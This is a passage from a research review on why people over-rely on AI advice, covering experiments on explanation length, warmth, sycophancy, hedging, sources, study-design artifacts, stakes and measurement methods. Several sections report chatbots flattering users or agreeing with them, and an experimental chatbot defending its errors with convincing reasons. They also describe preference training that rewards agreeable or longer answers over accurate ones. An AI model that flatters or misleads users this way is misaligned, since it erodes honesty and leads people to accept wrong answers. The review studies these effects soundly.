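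Much of this looks like shallow processing, but copying is a weak test of it. Pasting a paragraph carries its errors into the finished work, so frequent copying is partly overreliance itself rather than separate evidence of its cause. The researchers also limited the tasks to 15 minutes so that people would need the chatbot's help. Liu and colleagues criticise studies of final answers for not separating rational reliance from blind compliance, but someone with little time and good reason to trust the chatbot might click the same way as someone who wasn't paying attention.

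Inattention doesn't explain one pattern of overreliance. In the ranking task, a group of nine people with high overreliance paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window before adopting the chatbot's answer. They seem to have had doubts and tried to resolve them by questioning the chatbot, which had been instructed to defend its errors with convincing reasons. More thought would probably not have helped them unless it had led them to check the answer elsewhere.

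## Does the way an assistant writes raise trust beyond its accuracy?

Even attentive users often have to judge a chatbot's answer by how it reads, because they don't already know the answer. A language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, so its style may lead people to trust it more than its accuracy justifies. In experiments that changed the wording around an answer but kept the answer the same, extra length and explanations have raised trust in right and wrong answers alike, and warmth may do so too. Accurate sources, and possibly visible contradictions, have helped people reject wrong answers. Expressions of doubt can also help, especially if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong.

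Fluency is the hardest cue to isolate, because these experiments mostly compare one fluent text with another. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several people called a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". This is consistent with the idea that fluency raises trust, but people don't always know why they trusted something.

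### Length and explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its text. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from one of three older language models and estimated the chance each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

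People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about likely errors that their explanations didn't convey.

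A second experiment with 179 people varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the typical long version had 115 words, the short version 34, and the version with no reasons 9. People were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with none (57%). Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuade people more than one-line hints, which fits this pattern, although a conversation also adds new arguments.

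Those participants rated the model's answers, whereas *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people acted on such answers. The researchers asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two options each, and showed them answers from a fictional model that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

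| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is why participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when nothing was added to the answer. The rates count all agreement, including from any participants who would have given the same answer on their own, so they overstate overreliance. The differences between the rows still show how each addition affected agreement.

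Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, the increase was larger for right answers (11 points against 5), but with sources it was slightly larger for wrong ones (9 against 7), so explanations did not clearly help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake. For wrong answers without sources, adding an explanation lowered that rate from 65% to 28%.

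### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. For each question, a chatbot suggested one of four options, and it was wrong on three of the six. Half the participants saw neutral replies, while the others saw the same replies in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

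The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = .030), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. However, the estimate for right answers was almost as large (p = .057), which looks more like a general rise in agreement than a specific effect on wrong answers. Even a general rise is uncertain, because the effect across all answers was not significant (p = .077). The chatbots also differed only modestly in how warm people found them, with average ratings of 4.8 out of 7 for the neutral one and 5.7 for the warm one.

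Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to be a habit, as 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. If tone matters, it probably affects how much weight people give an answer more than whether they check it.

### Agreement and praise

A chatbot can also gain users' trust by taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a personal dispute whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them.

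People trusted the approving AI more. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes and in the live chats, they rated its competence 6–8% higher and its integrity 6–9% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise. In the imagined disputes, the reply they trusted more contradicted the forum's verdict, which was the closest thing to a correct answer in these experiments.

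Part of the difference may come from people losing trust in an AI that criticised them, since no group received a neutral reply. A neutral reply would have been hard to write, because people often took attempts at one as approval. The experiments also changed the verdict along with the flattery, so they show that people trust an adviser more for agreeing with them, not that a flattering style raises trust when the answer stays the same. When Cheng and colleagues varied the style separately, a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

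Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise independently. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either shifted to the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and that either complimented the user or stayed neutral in tone. People found the agreeing chatbot more authentic than the balanced one when neither gave compliments (4.09 against 3.71 out of 7), but less authentic when both did (3.55 against 4.03). People who rated the chatbot as more authentic also tended to trust it more.

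People may therefore be wary of a chatbot that openly flatters them but not of one that quietly agrees with them. But the evidence is weak, because participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The experiment also dealt with opinions about driverless cars, which have no correct answer, so it can't show whether people would have accepted more errors.

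### Saying "I'm not sure"

People rely much more on answers that sound certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on those beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Even when an answer began "I would answer it's", which doesn't claim certainty, they relied on it 68% of the time.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges (expressions of doubt) help people reject wrong answers. The study asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight questions right. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not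 sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but"). The rest of each answer stayed the same.

First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without any AI got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges restored most of the accuracy people lost by using an AI that was wrong half the time.

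An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within the two groups that saw hedges.

| Type of hedge | Answer shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Without hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First person | With hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | Without hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal | With hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

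The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They still reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, probably because they made people check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

Random hedges would be less useful on a more accurate system. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and people respond to it as they did to the impersonal hedges in the table. They would get about 82 right if it never hedged, but only 76 if it hedged every answer, because they would reject too many correct answers. If it hedged only its 20 wrong answers, they would get about 85 right.

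Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that language models could hedge fairly well, since their internal confidence is a reasonable guide to their errors. In the second experiment, each explanation expressed low, medium or high certainty. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using responses they had already collected, so nobody used a system that always hedged this way.

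On the multiple-choice questions, wording that matched the model's confidence helped people judge the model better but didn't make their own answers more accurate. Most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look the answer up, as the people answering medical questions could.

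### Sources and visible contradictions

In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which explanations failed to do. Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement by 6 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 10 when it was wrong. Adding an explanation as well raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of that reduction.

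Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right and ended up with the AI's wrong answer on the other 63%. Those who saw the links but didn't open them got 24% right. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

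The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so people who opened them could often find evidence against a wrong answer. The experiment didn't test false or irrelevant citations, which might look just as authoritative without offering such evidence. Links alone do seem to impress people, who rated the justification for a wrong answer 2.81 out of 7 without sources and 3.90 with them. In the 2024 medical experiment, one person assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

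Contradictions within an answer can also make people less likely to agree with it. In the 2025 experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

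Kim and colleagues didn't insert these contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the others in ways that made their errors easier to spot. No right answer contained a contradiction either, so we don't know whether a contradiction would lead people to reject good advice. And about seven in ten people still agreed with the answer when it contained a contradiction that most readers could have noticed.

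### How training could produce these cues

Developers often train chatbots by having people compare pairs of answers, then adjusting the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. This rewards accuracy only if the people comparing answers notice errors. Suppose they compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and 30% of the time they notice the error and choose the correct answer. When they miss the error, they choose the longer answer 80% of the time. The wrong answer then wins 56% of the comparisons, and training on those choices would make the model more likely to write answers like it.

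The evidence for this account is strongest for replies that agree with the user. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated approving replies about 9–15% higher in quality, and that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They infer that training on user satisfaction has probably made models more flattering, but they didn't train any models in their experiments. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites research that traces sycophancy at least partly to human preference data that reward agreeable answers. According to Sun and Wang, OpenAI acknowledged after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that optimising for short-term satisfaction had made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

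The link between training and longer answers is more of an inference. Kim and colleagues think chatbots explain their answers by default because people tend to prefer longer, more detailed replies, but they didn't test this. None of these experiments followed the whole process, from people's preferences through training to users accepting more wrong answers.

Training on approval could also remove helpful cues. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). A developer who chose between the two versions based on how much people wanted to use them would pick the one that led to more mistakes.

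## How much of the overreliance is produced by the experiments themselves?

Most measurements of overreliance come from tasks that researchers invented. Participants typically judge dozens of similar cases in one sitting, with little at stake and help from an AI whose mistakes the researchers chose. If those conditions make people careless or unusually trusting, overreliance may be less common in ordinary life than in the experiments. Other experimental conditions could make people look more careful than they are.

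### Long series of similar tasks

A long series of cases should raise overreliance if people get tired and stop checking. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), list seven earlier studies that found overreliance, in which participants judged between 20 and 50 cases. To test whether length mattered, they asked 47 people to sort 50 short biographies by profession, a task like the one in the 2024 experiment on ambiguous biographies. Participants saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. The researchers split the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with one wrong prediction, so they could track overreliance over the series. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while others had at least an hour between blocks.

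In the single session, agreement with the wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, according to the study's regression model. Time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

Short sessions did not clearly help. Overreliance fell slightly over the series among people who did short sessions without explanations, but it rose among those who saw explanations. The group that saw explanations also accepted about 11 percentage points more wrong predictions than people in the single session. That gap was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues analysed the blocks, but comparing participants' individual averages showed no significant effect of session length (p = .208). The second test is more trustworthy because each of the four groups had only about 12 people, and the block analysis treats ten measurements of the same people as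 if they were independent.

The study can't separate fatigue from growing trust. By the end, participants had read 50 biographies and seen 40 correct predictions, and someone who trusts a model will also agree with it more and decide faster. The breaks should have reduced fatigue without removing trust, but participants complained about the number of sessions, so the task may have been just as tiresome with breaks.

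A clearer test would have three groups judge the same final biographies with the model's help. One group would start fresh, another would first judge 40 biographies alone, and the third would first judge 40 with the model. Fatigue should raise overreliance in both groups that had already judged 40 biographies, whereas trust gained from experience should raise it only in the group that had used the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 47% and 60%, the study would need about 230 people per group if each judged one wrong prediction, and fewer if each judged several.

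Even if fatigue caused the whole increase, it can't explain why people agreed with nearly half of the wrong predictions in the first block. Some people would have made the same mistakes alone, but the assistants that Jones and colleagues tested also persuaded people on the first question.

A long series doesn't have to make people worse, either. The 23 experienced quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* competed for prizes in sessions of about two hours and saw how their AI teammates performed as they played. When two AI teammates disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. The question themes changed between rounds, so practice may not explain all the improvement.

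### Low stakes

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI advice that recruited online workers. Of the 88 that described payment, 41 mentioned only a fixed amount, so their participants apparently earned no more for being right. In a workplace, by contrast, a mistake might harm a patient or lose someone a job.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why low stakes should raise overreliance. Unlike the earlier formula for checking, theirs allows for people who might still be wrong after making an effort. A person who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer when

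chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving the problem takes effort worth 0.6 pence. Someone who would solve it correctly 80% of the time should then accept any AI answer with at least a 70% chance of being right. If the reward were £6, the threshold would be 79.9%.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether changing the payment changed reliance. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures, either by accepting the AI's label or by choosing their own. With the usual payment for right answers, people accepted the label without trying the problem 50.5% of the time. This fell to 13.0% when half of the payment depended on solving the problem themselves. A third group, who could earn a bonus for independent work only when the AI's confidence was low, accepted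 the label 19.9% of the time.

Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% with the usual payment, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Some people earned the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to solve the problem themselves and then entering the AI's answer. A payment rule can therefore greatly change how often people appear to rely on an AI, with little effect on their accuracy.

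Higher stakes don't always reduce overreliance. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose a bone disease in imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but needed higher accuracy to keep the full amount. The high-stakes group spent longer on each case with the AI, yet overrelied on it more. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, the typical participant kept that answer 33% of the time with high stakes and 42% with low stakes. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054).

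Johnson suggests that pressure makes people defer when they can't confirm their own judgement. That would explain why a larger reward helped in the maze experiments, where people could check a route, but not here. But the typical participant in both groups gave the task the highest possible importance rating, so the stakes may not have felt very different to the two groups.

### Unfamiliar subjects and no outside sources

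People should rely on AI more when they know little about a subject, and the tutors in *AI Knows Best?* did accept fewer wrong labels than the public. But expertise only partly protects against overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

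Experiments that take away outside sources should also raise overreliance, because participants can't search the web or ask a colleague as they could outside the laboratory. One experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that good evidence helps. Fact-checkers who saw search results and the evidence an AI had selected, but not its verdict, got 79.3% of claims right when the AI's judgement was correct, compared with 71.3% without its help. When its judgement was wrong, they did about as well with the evidence as without it (64.0% against 61.5%).

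Access to other sources may not be enough to prevent overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could use their ordinary reference sources. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice. The trial doesn't show how much worse the doctors given the errors would have done without their reference sources.

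### Questions on which the AI fails

Researchers can measure overreliance only when the AI is wrong, so they often choose questions it gets wrong or plant errors in its advice. Choosing how often the AI is wrong can make the same behaviour look sensible or disastrous. Suppose a person working alone gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right. When an AI contradicts them, they accept 80% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If their errors and the AI's are independent, their final score depends on how often the AI is wrong.

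| AI's wrong answers out of 100 | Right answers the person abandons | Wrong answers the person corrects | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 34.2 | 91.8 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 28.8 | 79.2 |
| 50 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 54.0 |
| 100 | 48.0 | 0 | 12.0 |

Overreliance is 80% in every row. When the AI errs on 5% of questions, it is right in 38 of the 41 disagreements, and a person who follows it gains far more right answers than they lose. When it errs on all of them, a person with the same habit loses 48 right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues, whose film questions came close to the last row, say they have not yet tested an AI that is usually right.

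The AI's error rate can also affect whether a design appears to improve reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75% of cases, and more detailed advice with explanations raised "appropriate reliance" (accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice) from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants had become more willing to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, accepting 77% of its right answers instead of 68%, but rejecting only 36% of its wrong ones instead of 44%. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right in only 25% of cases, their appropriate reliance would have fallen from about 50% to 46%.

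The doctors' trial may have the same problem, because the advice given to the flawed group contained an error in three of the six cases. The flawed advice lowered scores by 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points on each of them. At the same loss per error, an error in one case out of 20 would lower the average score by only about 1.4 points.

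But rarer errors may also be harder to notice. *The message matters* (2024) explains that radiologists and other people who search images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one part of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. If the same is true of people checking an AI's answers, experiments with many errors could overstate the total number of wrong answers people accept but understate the share of errors they miss. A 2019 review, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, supports this concern, reporting that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

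### Hints that the AI is worth using

Researchers sometimes give participants a reason to trust the AI before it makes a mistake. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product. Johnson also made the first six AI answers correct, to prevent an early error from affecting people's view of the system. Starting with correct answers should raise reliance on later wrong ones, but neither experiment had a comparison group without the good start, so the size of the effect is unknown. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, when people received feedback, a good record made them follow a wrong answer more often.

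Participants may assume that an AI is useful because researchers have asked them to use it. In about a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the AI was simulated. Participants in such studies have little reason to suspect that the researchers invented its answers, and they have no earlier experience with it to judge by.

Workplaces can discourage people from relying on AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. A personnel specialist would assess them, and the best could return for better-paid work. Workers changed their answer to the AI's in 30.5% of cases when the specialist would see only their accuracy, but in 26.2% when the specialist would also see how often they changed it. Accuracy was also lower in the second condition, at 76.4% rather than 79.1%. Returning workers whom Almog later asked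 to evaluate each other did penalise reliance on AI, and they treated three extra uses of its advice as slightly worse than one wrong answer. Experiments in which nobody sees how often people follow the AI may therefore overstate how much people rely on it at work.

### What people do in real conversations

Records of real conversations avoid many of these artificial conditions, since people bring their own questions. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to provide. They used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or confirmation, disputed the answer, or offered a correction. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer.

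The other 71.3% is not an overreliance rate, because the researchers didn't know which answers were wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and users question 29. Those 29 could include all 10 wrong answers or none. A user who carried on might have checked the answer elsewhere, and people who left the conversation don't appear in the figures. The conversations may also be unusual, since people chose to share them.

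Only 1.46% of the answers contained a link or other preserved source that users could inspect, although 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority. Laboratory experiments that supply relevant links with every answer may therefore make checking easier than it usually is in these conversations.

Users also questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). An experiment with only one kind of task can easily miss this variation.

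### Which findings hold outside the laboratory

Studies of professionals confirm that AI advice can mislead people who know the subject, but most of them used invented cases or planted errors. Professionals can also recognise an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings. They agreed much less with planted errors than with correct ratings. After seeing an error, they changed their own ratings only 21% of the time, and the study classed 17% of those changes as misdirected. Agreement with bad advice was therefore less of a problem here than in experiments where people had no opinion of their own.

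Evidence from real work is stronger for underreliance. Almog cites studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts in which professionals underused AI recommendations. People in some experiments also gave too little weight to an accurate algorithm, though professionals may do so for different reasons.

The finding that expressions of doubt encourage people to check carries over only weakly to Biswas and Lin's conversations. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support, relative to carrying on, once the researchers accounted for the topic, the model and other features. The researchers did not randomly assign the wording, and the records can't show whether the extra questions helped anyone reject an error.

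Researchers have largely not tested, outside experiments, how high overreliance rates are or how they change over a long series of decisions or when people must answer before they see advice. To measure overreliance at work, researchers need to know what people would have decided alone and, later, which answers were wrong. Breast screening provides some of this information, because some missed cancers are found before the next appointment. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, described by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). Some readers may still have missed cancers because the AI did. In a smaller study, which used a set of cases chosen to contain many errors, ten British readers found 71% of the cancers the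 AI missed when they worked without it and 39% when they worked with it. The Swedish results show that a system can improve care overall even if its mistakes sometimes mislead the people who use it.

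## Which experiments can tell the causes apart?

Records from real work show what people did with AI advice, but rarely why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that its warnings were usually right. But the number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled, so they may have had less time to question it. A change in the software or in the patients could also have lowered the rejection rate.

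Experiments that measure only how often people follow advice can't show why they follow it. Suppose four people each accept 60% of the wrong advice that contradicts their own judgment. One thinks the AI is very accurate, another doubts their own ability, a third doesn't want to spend time checking, and a fourth finds the AI's wording convincing. Observing more people like these would make the rate more precise but wouldn't explain it. To separate the causes, an experiment has to change one while keeping the others the same, or measure something that the causes would affect differently.

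### What different designs isolate

Having people answer alone first removes chance agreement, but it can also hide how much people rely on AI to save effort. Someone who has already searched a 200-page contract saves little effort by accepting the AI's answer.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also change how people treat it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered first came closer to the best overall rate of following the AI, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

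Researchers can instead show the advice immediately and have a separate group answer the same questions without AI. Suppose 70% of people who see wrong advice on a two-option question agree with it, and 25% of the comparison group choose the same wrong answer on their own. The advice then misled about 45 of every 75 people who would otherwise have been right, an overreliance rate of 60%. Researchers can estimate group averages this way, but they can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

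Researchers can test the effect of information by giving everyone identical advice and changing only the description of the AI, as Yin and colleagues did with accuracy figures. If they assign the descriptions at random, differences in ability or in the questions can't explain the result. But the comparison doesn't show which belief the description changed. For example, a description of a system's method may affect trust by leading people to believe the system is accurate.

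Testing several kinds of information on the same task makes it easier to compare them. Ahn (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared interpretability and outcome feedback in preregistered experiments with 1,511 people. Making the model easier to interpret did not reliably raise trust, while outcome feedback had a larger and more consistent effect. Trust sometimes rose without a similar improvement in performance. Jones and colleagues also assigned feedback at random, so they could attribute the difference in reliance to the feedback rather than to the people who received it.

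An experiment on difficulty needs an AI that is equally accurate on easy and hard questions. Otherwise, people might follow it more on hard questions because it does better on them. Even with equal accuracy, hard questions can take more effort and also make people less confident in themselves, so the maze studies couldn't completely rule out trust as an explanation. Tracking reliance over a long session, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2023, has a similar problem because people can get tired and come to trust the AI more at the same time.

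### Betting on the AI and on oneself

Asking people to bet on their beliefs can help separate those beliefs from effort. Before the test, participants state the chance that the AI will get a question right and the chance that they would get it right themselves if they worked carefully. One common payment rule rewards honest answers by giving them a fixed prize with this probability:

chance of winning = 1 − (stated chance − outcome)²

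The outcome is 1 if the AI's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who thinks the AI is 70% likely to be right and says 70% has, by their own estimate, a 79% chance of winning. That falls to 75% if they say 50%, and to 70% if they say 100%.

Someone who bets that the AI has an 80% chance of being right, and that they have a 60% chance themselves, has good reason to follow it. If they give the AI 60% and their own careful work 80% but accept its answers anyway, they are probably saving effort. Researchers can test this by raising the pay for right answers, which gives people no new information about the AI. If people then accept less wrong advice but their bets stay the same, effort is a more likely explanation than beliefs. In the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues found that people paid for accuracy asked for the AI's advice less often and overrode it more often, which fits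 the effort explanation.

Asking for bets can affect the behaviour that researchers want to explain. In the lie detection experiment *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the researchers asked people about the AI's accuracy only at the end, because they thought an earlier question might affect whether people switched to the AI's answer. But by then people's decisions may have influenced their beliefs. One solution is to ask a randomly chosen half of the participants beforehand and compare their behaviour with the other half's.

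Stated beliefs may also not show small changes of mind. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated its future accuracy from 0 to 100. In 67.3% of cases they gave the same rating as before. Some may have learned nothing, but others may have rounded their answers or changed their minds too little to move the slider. A researcher who assumed that unchanged ratings meant unchanged beliefs could mistake a change in reliance caused by beliefs for one caused by effort.

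### Why a trust rating and a mediation analysis are not enough

Many experimenters measure trust with a questionnaire after the task and then run a mediation analysis. If a new description of an AI changes how often people follow the AI's advice, the analysis tries to estimate how much of that change came through trust. It multiplies the description's effect on trust by the difference in reliance between people who read the same description but have higher or lower trust.

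The weakness is that researchers randomly assign the description of the AI but not people's trust in it. Suppose half the people in an experiment are unsure of themselves and half are confident. Suppose also that a new description raises everyone's trust by one point on a ten-point scale but doesn't change how often they follow the AI.

| | Trust, old description | Trust, new description | Advice followed, either description |
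|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of themselves | 6 | 7 | 80% |
| Confident | 4 | 5 | 40% |

Among people who read the same description, each extra point of trust goes with 20 percentage points more reliance. Trust had no influence on reliance here, because self-doubt raised both. A mediation analysis would still multiply the 20 points by the one-point rise in trust, giving a false estimate that trust increased reliance by 20 points. Because the total effect is zero, it would also give a "direct effect" of −20 points.

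The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that omitted causes, such as self-doubt, bias nearly every published mediation analysis. Measurement error can also produce a false result, as can an effect that runs in the opposite direction. For example, someone who has just followed an AI 20 times may rate it as highly trustworthy to justify having done so. Measuring trust before the task would remove this problem, but not the influence of self-doubt.

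More elaborate statistics don't solve this. *That's a lot to PROCESS! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* (Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues) explains that researchers can't find the right causal model by reversing its arrows or checking which version fits the data best. Experiments that try to change trust directly are better, but *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that they can't remove some threats to mediation analysis. For example, a message meant to raise trust may also make people less careful, so a rise in reliance wouldn't show that trust was the cause.

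### Separating caution from discernment

When overreliance falls, people may have become better at spotting wrong advice, or only more cautious about all advice. Signal detection theory can separate the two. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to a person, who accepts it if it passes some threshold. Right advice seems more convincing on average, but some wrong advice seems more convincing than some right advice.

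Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance on this scale between the averages for right and wrong advice. Bias, written c, measures where the person sets the threshold. People with a negative c tend to accept advice, and people with a positive c tend to reject it.

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

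The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| 80% | 43% | 1.02 | −0.33 |
| 90% | 43% | 1.46 | −0.55 |

If a warning moves people from the first row to the second, overreliance falls by 17 points but sensitivity barely changes, so they have only become more cautious. If it moves them to the third row, they have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

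Caution alone can still help when the AI is wrong in most disagreements. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 50 two-option questions and the AI is right on 35. The person would average 37.5 correct answers with the rates in the first row and 36.6 with those in the second, so caution would slightly lower their score. If the AI were right on only 15, caution would raise their score from 27.5 to about 32.

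In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and feedback together raised sensitivity from about 0.3 to 1.2, so people had become better at telling right chatbot answers from wrong ones, not just more cautious. The rates used to calculate these values include answers people would have given anyway, so the exact figures are uncertain.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets, including studies of skin cancer, hotel reviews and deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6, which means people were poor at judging the advice and reluctant to take it. The experiments were published between 2019 and 2024 and mostly used systems that gave a simple classification, so the reluctance may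 not apply to chatbots.

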